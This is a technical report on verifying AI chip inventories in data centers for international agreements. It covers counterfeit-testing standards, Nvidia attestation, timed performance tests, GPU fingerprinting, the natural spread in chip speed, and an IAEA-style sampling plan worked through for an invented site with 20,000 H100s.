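First, an engineer at the organisation that will use the part scores the risk. The score depends on the supplier, what would happen if the part or the whole product failed, and any shortages or earlier reports of fakes. The score places the part at one of five levels, from very low to critical, and higher levels require more testing.

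The moderate level is the default when nobody has given a risk score. For complex parts, it consists of ten tests. The laboratory looks over the whole lot and then inspects a sample in detail for wrong dimensions and signs of new markings or resurfacing. It uses X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements, to check the metal on the leads and the other materials. It also takes X-ray images, opens some packages and runs a simple electrical test.

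PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for accrediting laboratories, describes a test sequence that starts with cheap, effective and easy tests. Its sampling rule is zero acceptance, which the IAEA also uses. If one part in the sample looks counterfeit, the laboratory stops, and the customer decides whether to reject the lot, enlarge the sample or test everything. Lots of more than 200 parts have one sampling table, and smaller lots have another.

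A laboratory has to compare the part with something and state in its report what it used. According to PJLA, it can use an authentic sample, the limits in the data sheet or both. If it has neither, it can check whether the parts in the lot are consistent with each other. A completely different die, or no die at all, may be conclusive by itself, but weaker signs may be inconclusive even in combination.

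In a data center, comparing chips with each other would work well against an operator who had replaced 100 chips out of 10,000, because the replacements would differ from the rest. It would fail if most of the chips were identical fakes. An inspectorate should therefore get its own reference chips, preferably from the manufacturer. It would need several, since a manufacturer may change small components during production, so genuine boards can differ.

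The standard also has a counterpart to the IAEA's optimized sampling plan. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) describes how to select the tests that cover the most defects within a limit on cost and time, at every risk level except critical. It measures coverage as the average confidence of detecting each relevant defect, drawn from a list of 69 defects that includes missing wires and incorrect materials.

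The target confidence at the moderate level is 65%. An inspector shouldn't use this figure as an identification probability, because it isn't the measured share of fakes that laboratories catch. Azarian says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work. A test that detects most of the 69 defects could also miss a weaker accelerator, which might be a genuine part.

SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) warns that no amount of testing can confirm that a part is authentic. Confirming this takes an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer, and the standard doesn't apply to parts that come directly from an authorised supplier with a record of that chain. An operator may have an excellent record for its chips, but an inspector can rely on it only up to delivery, because the operator might have swapped the chips afterwards.

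### Measured error rates

Research on counterfeit chips often reports a single accuracy figure, which doesn't separate missed fakes from false alarms. *FedEDAuth* (2026), for example, cites a physical inspection method with 83% accuracy. If that method wrongly flagged 17% of correct chips, a sample of 296 would produce about 50 false alarms. If most of its errors were missed fakes, there would be fewer false alarms, but the sampling plan would need a larger sample.

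The same review describes a technique that sends terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, through the surface of a package. Researchers could distinguish authentic packages from counterfeit ones by analysing the signals. Such a test could detect a package made of the wrong material, but H20 and H100 packages are presumably made of the same materials.

*PDNPulse* shows how results can vary between products. It compares the electrical properties of the wiring that supplies power to a board, using genuine boards and boards with counterfeit chips or components. On one type of development board, the measurements distinguished genuine chips from counterfeits. On a second type, a single threshold missed some counterfeits and flagged some genuine boards. Examining the pattern of several measurements together worked better.

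The researchers also removed and resoldered the main chip on every board of the first type, genuine and counterfeit, to check how much the soldering affected the results. An inspectorate would need a similar control, because a repaired accelerator might otherwise look like a substituted one. The third product they tested was a desktop motherboard, so the study gives no error rate for AI accelerators.

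No study seems to have measured how often inspectors would recognise a fake H100 by eye, X-ray or ultrasound. Results for older chips may not apply to the H100, and some are hard to confirm even for those older chips. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results from all 30 sets of published software and data in their review, and succeeded with seven.

An inspectorate could measure the error rates itself by giving inspectors a mixture of genuine and substituted modules, without telling them which were which, and recording their mistakes. If the inspectors recognised all of 59 substitutes, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that they had at least a 95% chance of identifying a substitute of that kind, but a government might still build substitutes that are harder to recognise.

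### One die, several models

A large die often has a few faulty circuits. Manufacturers therefore divide it into repeated blocks, switch off the faulty ones and sell the die as a model that needs fewer blocks. They can also switch off working blocks to make a weaker model, as Nvidia did to comply with export limits.

The full GH100 die, used in the H100, has 144 computing blocks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that 132 are active in one version of the H100, 114 in another and 78 in the H20. The H20's other 66 blocks are still on the die. Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia probably has enough defective GH100 dies to turn into H20s, so an inspector couldn't assume that an H20's inactive blocks work.

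Disabled blocks explain only part of why the H20 is slower than the H100. The H20 has 59% as many active blocks but only 15% of the arithmetic speed. Nvidia must also have restricted the active blocks, and this restriction might not be visible under a microscope.

These comparisons show where the problem arises:

| Models | Same die? | Physical difference |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | Yes | None known, because the A800 mainly has slower links |
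| H100 and H800 | Yes | None known, for the same reason |
| H200 and H20 | Yes | Possibly the type of memory, but both have six stacks |
| H100 (80 GB) and H20 | Yes | Five working memory stacks in the H100 and probably six in the H20 |
| H100 module and H100 card | Yes | Different boards |
| H100 and L20 | No, the L20 uses AD102 | Different die, board and memory |
| H100 and L2 | No, the L2 uses AD104 | Different die, board and memory |

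The H200 and H20 are the most worrying pair, because the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. If an agreement capped computing power, an operator could list H200s as H20s, and an inspector who opened one would find the die expected in an H20. An X-ray of the memory stacks might make the 80 GB H100 easier to tell from an H20, unless the operator had bought a version of the H100 with more memory.

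Manufacturers commonly make such restrictions permanent by blowing fuses on the die, and they can impose others through firmware. With the manufacturer's help, a laboratory might find the fuses and read some of them under an electron microscope, but doing so would destroy the chip and reveal nothing about the firmware. Nvidia might refuse to help. According to Data Center Dynamics, it declined to disclose exactly how the H800 differed from the H100 when it introduced the chip. Press figures for the H800's link speed range from about 300 to 450 GB/s.

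Factory records could provide some of the missing information. The industry standard SEMI E142 covers records of where each die lay on its wafer and which package it went into. If Nvidia kept such records and shared them, an inspector could look up the model that each die became. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that assembly companies have been slow to adopt the standard and that the industry still lacks a standard identity for individual chips. The inspector would also need a reliable way to link the chip in the rack to its record. The operator could copy a printed code, so this probably requires an electronic test.

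### The cost of reaching the chip

To examine the package of an accelerator in service, technicians must shut down the server, remove the cooling and clean the die. Afterwards they must apply new thermal paste, refit the cooling evenly and test the server. The exposed silicon is brittle, and poor contact with the cooling can make the chip overheat later.

Random sampling spreads this work over many servers. If 100 of 10,000 chips are false, a random sample of 296 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Those 296 chips would sit in about 267 of the 1,250 eight-chip servers. If each server takes one technician four hours, which is only an assumption, ten technicians would need about 13 working days.

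Examining all eight chips in 37 servers would cover the same number of chips, 296, with much less work. But if the operator had concentrated the 100 false chips in 13 servers, the chance of opening at least one of those servers would be only 32%.

The lost computing time depends on how the operator uses the servers. If each server can stop for four hours without affecting the others, the hall loses less than one hour of its total output. If every chip checked put 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumed when estimating the burden of inspections, the hall would lose about three days of output. The higher figure is more plausible for a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to work together.

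Destructive tests are far too expensive at this scale. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025, so opening 296 would destroy more than $9 million worth of chips. *Silicon Dating* (2020) notes that laboratories can run destructive tests on only a small part of a lot, which makes them less likely to find a few counterfeits in a large one. If inspectors opened only five of the 10,000 chips, they would have about a 5% chance of picking at least one of the 100 false ones.

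Five chips could be enough to check the design at the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips match the approved design. A design change would normally affect every chip from the same production run, so a single chip would reveal it if the laboratory could recognise the change. This check wouldn't detect a swap after delivery.

The easiest time to examine a chip's package is before installation, when it has no cooling attached and isn't doing any work. Inspectors could photograph the package, watch technicians fit the heat sink, and then put a seal across its screws. On later visits they would still have to pull out the server, but they could check the seal without removing the cooling. At the American supercomputing center's failure rate, a hall with 10,000 chips would need about 45 new seals a year for replacement chips. For the millions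 of chips already in service, somebody would have to remove the heat sink at least once.

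## Electronic tests on running chips

Inspectors can test a running accelerator electronically without removing its cooling, and these tests can distinguish some models that share a die, such as the H100 and the H800. But the results come from hardware the operator owns, often through software the operator runs, so the strength of the evidence depends on whom the inspector has to trust.

### Attestation

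Attestation uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. Nvidia fuses a private key into each chip at the factory and says it never exposes this key to software, firmware or the server. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

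The test has five steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a long random number, called a *nonce*. Nobody can predict this number, so the operator can't replay a recording of an earlier answer.
2. The chip computes a digest of its firmware and settings, adds the nonce and signs the result.
3. The inspector checks that the certificate comes from Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked it.
4. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1.
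5. The inspector compares the digest with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of the final result, which include a hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and whether the chip's debugging functions are on. The list has no entry for speed, memory size or bandwidth.

Attestation can reveal gross defects, because a dummy or a dead chip can't sign anything. It can also reveal partial defects if the identifier doesn't match the declared chip. But Nvidia's list doesn't specify whether the "hardware model" distinguishes products that share a die. If the hardware model names only the die, an inspector would also need Nvidia's factory records to tell an H100 from an H20. Attestation can't reveal a bias defect.

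Nvidia introduced these features with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and lists the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as Blackwell products that support them. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single chip is the same in both generations. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains that attestation in an eight-chip H100 server can also cover the switches that connect the chips and check that the connections match the expected layout.

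Not every server supports attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) limits the eight-chip mode for Hopper to air-cooled systems. The security features also need an Intel or AMD processor with matching features. An inspector would have to find out in advance which servers in a hall support attestation.

A failed attestation isn't proof of cheating either. Nvidia can repair some Hopper chips by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the values that attestation checks. In an advisory, Nvidia warns that older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate, so a properly repaired chip can fail. The inspector should update the driver and repeat the test before drawing any conclusion.

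### Trusting the maker and the key

Any change to the messages would invalidate the signature, so the operator's software can carry them without being trusted. But the inspector has to trust Nvidia, which installs the keys, issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily avoid this. Intel's service, for example, forwards the evidence from Nvidia's accelerators to Nvidia for checking.

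An American inspectorate might accept this, but a Chinese one would have good reasons not to, since Nvidia is subject to American law. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

Nvidia discloses that its online checking service also collects the chip's unique identity and the user's IP address. An operator might object to giving Nvidia a record of which chips run where. The inspector could reduce this exposure by checking signatures on a separate computer.

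The more serious problem is that Nvidia designed attestation mainly to protect a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. In an inspection, the possible attacker owns the building and the chips, and may have access to a government's laboratories.

Researchers have compromised some attestation systems. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys from Nvidia's chips. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the private key the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

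The identification probability of attestation is hard to estimate. It is close to 100% while the keys are safe, but could be close to zero against an operator who has learned to extract them. Testing more chips wouldn't help much, since the same extraction method would probably work on all of them.

### Performance tests

In a performance test, the chip does a known amount of work and the inspector measures how long it takes. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 30,000, that is 54 trillion operations, which would take an H100 at least 55 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers.

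To test memory size, the inspector fills the chip's memory with random data, which the chip can't compress, and reads it all back. If the chip had stored some of the data in the server's main memory instead, reading it back would take much longer. To measure bandwidth, the inspector times the chip reading a large block from its own memory. To measure link speed, the inspector times a transfer to a neighbouring chip.

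These are the ideal results for the three Nvidia models compared earlier, calculated from their published specifications. The quoted link speeds are totals for both directions, so a one-way transfer runs at half the quoted speed.

| Test | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices of width 30,000 | 55 ms | 55 ms | 365 ms |
| Store random data | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Read 60 GB from memory | 18 ms | 18 ms | 15 ms |
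| Send 45 GB to a neighbouring chip | 100 ms | 225 ms | 100 ms |

No single test distinguishes all three models, but the arithmetic and link tests together do. Real chips do not reach these advertised speeds, so the inspector should compare the results with those of a reference chip.

If software on the operator's server reports how long a test took, the inspector is trusting the operator. The chip's built-in performance counters aren't much better. Ansari notes that the H100's counters are accessible through firmware and that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. They are also off when the chip runs in its full confidential mode.

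A more trustworthy test would go like this:

1. Technicians disconnect the server from the network, and the inspector starts it from a drive that the inspectorate has prepared.
2. A small device belonging to the inspector sends each chip a different random number, from which the chip generates its matrices.
3. Each chip multiplies matrices for several minutes, using every result in the next calculation, and returns a short digest of the final answer.
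4. The inspector's device records the time. The inspectorate repeats the calculation on its own reference chip to confirm that the answer is right.

All eight chips in the server have to run the test at the same time. Otherwise, one real H100 could do the work for seven weaker chips. Disconnecting the network also stops the operator from passing the work to a better chip elsewhere.

The inspector now has to trust only the inspectorate's clock and reference chip, and to assume that no hidden hardware is helping with the calculation. The operator's firmware could slow the calculation or corrupt the answer, but it couldn't make a weak chip produce the right answer on time. A drive from a foreign inspectorate could contain spyware. To protect the operator, both sides could examine the software beforehand, and technicians could remove the server's own storage during the test.

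A performance test can reveal gross and partial defects, and bias defects if they are large enough.

### How much identical chips differ

Two H100s with the same specification don't run at exactly the same speed, and these differences limit how small a bias defect the test can detect. The most detailed public study is by Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. They collected more than 18,800 hours of data from over 90% of the GPUs in five large American clusters. On every cluster, they ran the same kind of matrix multiplication:

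| Cluster | GPUs in the cluster | Model | Cooling | Variation in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 | Nvidia V100 | Water | 8% |
| Longhorn | 416 | Nvidia V100 | Air | 9% |
| Vortex | 216 | Nvidia V100 | Water | 9% |
| Corona | 328 | AMD MI60 | Air | 7% |
| Frontera | 360 | Nvidia RTX 5000 | Mineral oil | 5% |

These percentages leave out the outliers, the slowest of which took 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

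The spread depends heavily on the workload. On Longhorn, training the image-recognition model ResNet-50 on groups of four GPUs varied by 22%, and training the language model BERT varied by 8%. Two programs limited mainly by memory varied by only about 1%.

Most of the difference in matrix multiplication speed comes from the chips' power limit. Because of small manufacturing differences, some chips need more power than others to run at the same clock speed. A controller lowers the clock speed whenever a chip exceeds its limit, which was 300 watts for the V100. Sinha and colleagues compared two chips at 44°C that drew nearly the same power. One ran at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz, and their running times differed by 8%. Programs that mostly wait for memory rarely reach the power limit, so their running times vary less.

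Lowering the power limit increases the variation in speed between chips. In a separate test on 12 V100s, the variation was 9% at 300 watts and 18% at 150 watts. Water cooling kept the chips within a narrower range of temperatures but didn't reduce the variation.

The V100 dates from 2017, so newer measurements matter more for an inspector. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 V100s, A100s, H100s and H200s in working data centers. The spread between chips ranged from 1.6% to 14%, depending on the test. In one test, temperature limits set in software accounted for 76% of the changes in clock speed.

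They also timed transfers between chips. Large transfers within a server took almost the same time on every run, while some transfers between servers took up to ten times the average. Link speed is therefore best measured inside one server, with large blocks of data.

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) likewise reports notable differences between individual H100s and H200s under power limits. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says variability is getting worse as transistors shrink.

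Less evidence is available on how much separate components vary. *ClusterBench* (2026) says earlier studies used only whole applications and that nobody has studied component-level tests. That claim seems too strong, since matrix multiplication mostly tests the arithmetic units. But an inspectorate would need its own figures for the memory bandwidth and link speed of each chip model.

### From spread to identification probability

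Suppose an operator lists a chip as an H100 with full speed, but it is actually 5% slower. The inspector compares its speed with the average for H100s, so the natural spread between chips acts as measurement error. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sinha and colleagues define variation as the distance between the ends of the whiskers in a box plot, divided by the median. For a normal distribution, that distance is about 5.4 standard deviations. A variation of 8%, as on Summit, therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%.
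2. With the IAEA's threshold of three standard deviations, the inspector treats a chip as defective if it is more than 4.5% slower than average.
3. The IAEA's formula for the identification probability, with δ = 0.015 and s = 0.05, gives 1 − Φ(−0.35), or 64%.

The next table compares this with the 18% variation at a 150-watt limit, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3%:

| Missing speed | Identified with a 1.5% error | Identified with a 3.3% error |
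|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 6% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | about 50% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An inspector should therefore insist on full power and record the temperature. The figures come from V100s, so they are only illustrative for an H100. If the 14% that Golden and colleagues found is comparable, the standard deviation would be 2.6% and the test would detect a 5% shortfall only about 13% of the time.

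The formula also assumes that chip speeds are normally distributed, which isn't quite true in real clusters, so legitimate but unusually slow chips would cause more false alarms than the expected one in 740. On Frontera, two GPUs in one cabinet were far slower than the rest, and the administrators decided to check a pump that stirred the cooling oil. An inspector who finds a slow chip should look for such causes before accusing anyone.

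The spread in speed hardly matters for detecting partial defects. Suppose the inspector flags only chips that run at less than half the speed of the reference H100. Genuine H100s would rarely fail, because even the slowest outliers in the matrix tests ran at two thirds of the median speed. If the reference chip reaches 70% of its theoretical peak, an H20 running at its own full peak would reach only 21% of the reference speed, so the test would flag practically every H20.

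Small shortfalls are easier to detect if the inspector has timed the same chip before. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* reports that repeated runs on one chip typically varied by only 0.12% on Summit and 0.44% on Longhorn. *PAL* (2024), which builds on that study, adds that slow GPUs tend to stay slow. A chip that was 3% slower on a second visit would therefore stand out, even though a 3% difference between two chips is unremarkable. This would work less well on the AMD cluster, where repeated runs varied by 6%, and in Golden and colleagues' tests of typical chips, where they varied by 1% to 6.5%.

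### Fingerprinting

The manufacturing differences that make a performance test less precise can also help to identify a chip. For example, *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) found that four A100s in one server took different lengths of time to change their clock speed. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how to tell otherwise identical devices apart by the slightly different speeds of the processing units inside their graphics chips.

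Tee and Happel adapted the idea to data-center accelerators. Their program makes the processing blocks of a GPU race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The blocks reach the counter in an order that depends partly on tiny timing differences, and the numbers they read form the chip's fingerprint. The inspector supplies a random number, called a *seed*, that changes which parts of the chip take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

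The method has two phases:

1. Before a chip is sold, somebody runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints.
2. Later, the inspector picks a seed that nobody has used on that chip since, runs the program again and compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones. The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the differences between their numbers.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, or 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They stored eight of the ten runs and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

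If the inspectorate wanted 12 seeds per chip and eight runs per seed, the runs needed to register a chip would take less than five minutes.

But the 98.8% comes from an experiment in which every GPU was already in the database and the program picked the closest match, so it isn't an identification probability. If an operator installed an unregistered H200, this procedure would still match it to one of the 24. An inspector would instead have to compare the chip's fingerprint with that of the declared chip and reject the chip if the distance exceeded a threshold. The experiment doesn't show how many substitutes this test would accept or how many genuine chips it would reject.

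Tee and Happel say they also haven't tested whether fingerprints change with temperature, after transport or as a chip ages. Somebody might also find a way to calculate a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. They suggest developing several different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

A fingerprint can reveal any swap made after registration, including one H100 replaced by another, but it doesn't show whether the chip meets its specification. The inspector has to trust whoever registered the chip and be confident that nobody can imitate its fingerprint, but doesn't have to trust the maker's keys. For the millions of chips already in service, inspectors would have to take the first fingerprint on site. If the operator had already swapped a chip, the inspectors would register the substitute.

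### Combining the tests

Each test misses some kinds of cheating that another can catch. The table assumes that nobody has extracted a key or learned to imitate a fingerprint, and that the inspectorate registered the declared chip at the factory:

| What the operator did | Attestation | Timed workload | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed a dummy | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Listed an H20 as an H100 | Reveals it if the identifier shows the model | Reveals it | Reveals it |
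| Listed an H800 as an H100 | Reveals it if the identifier shows the model | Reveals it through the link speed | Reveals it |
| Swapped one H100 for another | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Overstated the speed by about 5% | Misses it | May reveal it | Misses it |
| Listed an H200 as an H20 | Reveals it if the identifier shows the model | Misses it if the operator slows the chip | Reveals it if the register shows the model |

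The best reason to combine attestation with a timed workload is that extracting a key doesn't make hardware faster. Suppose an operator moves an H100 to a secret site and leaves an H20 in its slot. If the operator has extracted the H100's key, the H20 might pass attestation using it, but it would take several times too long to finish the workload. To pass both tests, the operator would need a substitute as fast as the missing H100, which would defeat the purpose of the swap.

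Attestation also lets inspectors tell one H100 from another, which the timed workload can't do. Without an identity check, an operator could move the same working servers from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors. To make sure both tests reach the same chip, inspectors should run them in one session, over the same direct connection and with the network still disconnected.

Cankaya takes a similar view of AI verification in general, arguing that hardware keys, seals and physical fingerprints shouldn't be the only defence against counterfeits and tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes built-in security features as potentially the most informative way to monitor chips, but warns that states may not trust the suppliers and that insecure chips may need replacing.

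The combination of a timed workload and a signature check is weakest when an operator wants to hide computing power. The operator can deliberately slow down an H200 listed as an H20, so the timed workload adds almost nothing. If the operator can also make the chip sign as an H20, the results of both tests will match the false declaration. The inspector would then need a fingerprint taken at the factory, or an unbroken record of the chip's custody since it left.

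## A worked inspection plan for one data center

An inspector who can recognise a missing or substituted chip still has to decide how many chips to test. This plan applies the IAEA's sampling rules to an invented data center. Every input is an assumption:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Declared inventory | 20,000 working H100s |
| Arrangement | 2,500 servers with eight chips each |
| Value of each chip | 1 H100-equivalent |
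| Goal amount (M) | 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Accepted risk of missing a diversion of that size (β) | 0.1 |
| Weakest working substitute that looks like an H100 | H20, with 85% less arithmetic speed |
| Smallest loss that the functional test reveals | 10% |
| Identification probability | 1 at first, then 0.5 |

The goal amount also affects how often inspectors need to visit. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 293 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. An operator who diverted them the day after an annual inspection could finish the run before the next one, so inspectors would have to visit about every nine months.

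### Three sample sizes

The first calculation is for missing chips. To divert 1,000 H100-equivalents and leave the slots empty, an operator has to remove 1,000 chips, so D = 1,000:

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = 45.999, rounded up to 46

The inspectors number the chips on the list from 1 to 20,000 and draw 46 numbers at random. They then go to the slots listed for those 46 chips and check that each chip is there and has the right serial number. The IAEA warns its inspectors not to select only the items that are easy to reach, because a thief would then falsify the others. It also tells them not to use the same set of random numbers twice at one facility.

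The second calculation is for weaker substitutes. If an operator puts H20s in the empty slots, inspectors can't detect the swap by looking at the casing. The operator gains only 0.85 H100-equivalents per swap, so has to make 1,177 swaps. With D = 1,177, the formula gives 39.1, so inspectors need to run a functional test, such as a timed calculation, on 40 chips.

The third is for losses too small for the functional test to detect. If each false chip is just under 10% slower than declared, it takes about 10,000 of them to reach the goal amount. The formula gives 4.6, so inspectors run the most precise test on five chips. This test only has to detect losses between 5% and 10%, because even if all 20,000 chips were 4% slower than declared, the site would be short only 800 H100-equivalents, which is less than the goal amount.

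The precise test doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose all 20,000 chips are 5% slow and the test detects this in a given chip 64% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from the natural variation between chips. If the test's errors are independent, five tests have a 99% chance of finding at least one slow chip. An operator is unlikely to divert computing power this way, so these five tests mainly check whether the declared specification is accurate.

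Under the nested plan, inspectors select 46 chips. They run the precise test on five and the functional test on 35, and they check only the location and serial number of the other six.

### What the cheap check saves

At the fuel plant with 12,000 items, the cheap test greatly reduced the number of precise measurements. The visual check saves much less here:

| | Fuel plant | Data center | Data center with a better cheap check |
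|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss the cheap check can miss | 20% | 85% | 20% |
| Items in the sample | 470 | 46 | 46 |
| Items that need a better test | 96 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the sample that needs only the cheap check | 80% | 13% | 78% |

Getting past the visual check requires only 18% more false items, compared with five times as many for the fuel plant's cheap test. The last column shows that a cheap check able to reveal any loss above 20% would restore the savings.

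Even the small saving in the middle column is doubtful. If the operator replaced 1,000 chips with correctly labelled dummies, like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme, only the 40 functional and precise tests could reveal them, and the detection probability would fall to 87%.

The visual check isn't especially easy either, because inspectors have to remove the cooling to read a chip's markings, whereas it can stay in place during a functional test. It therefore makes sense to give all 46 chips the functional test, with an electronic identity check in the same session, and to give five of them the precise test as well. This takes 11 more functional tests than the nested plan and brings the detection probability for dummies back above 90%.

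### Testing whole servers

The functional test has to run on all eight chips in a server at once. The 46 selected chips will usually be in 45 or 46 different servers, so the inspectors will test up to 368 chips.

The extra results help more when the false chips are spread across many servers. If the operator has taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, 40% of the servers are affected, and a sample of 46 servers is practically certain to include one of them. But the operator could take all eight chips from each of 125 servers. The other seven chips in a selected server then add no information, and the detection probability stays at about 91%. The plan has to assume this worse case, so the inspectors can't reduce the sample to six servers just because six servers contain 48 chips.

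The extra results can also cause false alarms. If the inspectors applied the precise test's threshold of three standard deviations to all 368 chips and the errors were independent, they would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. For the chips that get only the functional test, they should use a much looser threshold, such as half the speed of a reference H100.

### Other goal amounts and a less reliable test

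With an identification probability of 0.5 and independent mistakes, the required sample roughly doubles. This table gives the sample sizes for three goal amounts:

| Goal amount | Missing chips | H20 substitutes | Losses below 10% | Missing chips, identified half the time | H20 substitutes, identified half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 456 | 387 | 46 | 911 | 773 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 40 | 5 | 92 | 79 |
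| 5,000 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 16 |

For the largest goal amount, the formula gives only one precise test, but the table lists three because that is the IAEA's working minimum. With only 20,000 chips, losses below 10% couldn't add up to 5,000 H100-equivalents anyway.

The goal amount affects the sample size far more than moderate improvements in the test do. Raising the identification probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the sample for missing chips from 92 to 52, while lowering the goal amount from 1,000 to 100 increases the sample about tenfold. An inspectorate should therefore settle the goal amount before it spends much on better instruments.

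The doubled samples are enough only if the test's mistakes are independent. Suppose inspectors test 46 chips for a diversion of 1,000, with an identification probability of 0.5. If the mistakes are independent, the inspectors have a 69% chance of detecting the diversion. But the operator may have found a trick that has a 50% chance of working, and that works on every false chip if it works on one. The detection probability is then 45%, and even testing all 20,000 chips would raise it only to 50%.

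### Inspector time and lost computing

The following estimate of inspection effort assumes 1.5 hours per server to disconnect it, check the chips' identities, run the functional test and return it to service. Each precise test adds two hours, and two inspectors are present throughout. An inspectorate should replace these assumed times with measurements from a trial.

For the goal amount of 1,000, the work takes two inspectors 46 × 1.5 + 5 × 2 = 79 hours. That is 158 inspector-hours, or about 20 eight-hour days for one person. Two pairs working in parallel could finish in a week. The IAEA measures its effort in a similar unit, the person-day of inspection, in which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours.

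According to an IAEA publication quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, checking the physical inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or as many as 140 person-days. The plan for 1,000 chips would take a small fraction of that, but a goal amount of 100 would take more.

The lost computing time is much less certain. If each server can stop without affecting the others, only the eight chips under test are idle. In a large training run, one stopped server may interrupt many others, so a second estimate uses Baker's figure of 100 chips idle for a day per chip examined. This table shows both cases, with the loss expressed as the time for which the whole site would have to stop to lose the same amount of computing:

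| Goal amount | Person-days of testing | Loss if servers stop independently | Loss under Baker's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 180 | 17 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | about 20 | 2 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| 5,000 | about 5 | 30 seconds | 1.2 hours |

Baker assumed that nuclear energy facilities lose an average of two days of production a year to inspections. The data center would lose much less than that with the plan for 1,000 chips, even under the pessimistic assumption. The operator could reduce the loss further by letting inspectors work during scheduled maintenance, as long as the inspectors still chose the servers.

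### If every chip passes

A clean result doesn't show that all 20,000 chips are present. The IAEA has a formula for the largest number of defects that is still plausible when a sample contains none:

U = ½(1 − β^(1/n))(2N − n + 1)

With N = 20,000, n = 46 and β = 0.1, U is 975.4, which the inspectors round up to 976. They can therefore say with 90% confidence that at most 976 of the listed chips are missing or false, as long as their test recognises every false chip. This is just below the goal amount, as it should be.

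The sample size in the formula should be 46, not 368, because the formula assumes that each chip was selected independently and the inspectors selected whole servers. Using 368 would give a limit of only 124 false chips, but an operator who had emptied whole servers could have removed far more than that and still had a good chance of passing.

Smaller diversions could easily go unnoticed. If 100 chips were missing, a sample of 46 would have a 21% chance of including at least one of them. If 500 were missing, the chance would be 69%. An inspectorate should therefore publish the goal amount and the detection probability along with a clean result.

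The result also applies only to the listed chips, not to undeclared ones elsewhere.

### If one chip fails

Under zero acceptance, a single defective chip starts an inquiry into whether the cause was a diversion or a mistake.

Record-keeping mistakes are likely. At the failure rate of the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier, this site would replace about 90 chips a year. If its records were a month behind, seven or eight chips would have the wrong serial number on the list at any time, and a sample of 46 would include one of them in about 1.7% of inspections. If one site in 100 had diverted 1,000 chips and all the others were honest but had this delay in their records, inspectors who found a defect should put the chance of a diversion at only about 35%.

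The kind of defect can change this estimate a lot. A working H100 with an unexpected serial number could well be a replacement that nobody has recorded yet. An H20 or a dummy labelled with the serial number of a missing H100 is much harder to explain as a clerical error.

Finding one defect also leaves the total number of false chips very uncertain. Scaling up from one in 46 gives an estimate of about 435 at the whole site. The IAEA's method for samples that contain defects puts the upper limit at about 1,700, with 90% confidence. There could also be just one false chip, although a sample of 46 would include it in only about one of every 435 inspections.

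The inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. They seal the server, repeat the test with a second device and ask for the repair records. If the chip is only slow, they also check its temperature and power limit.
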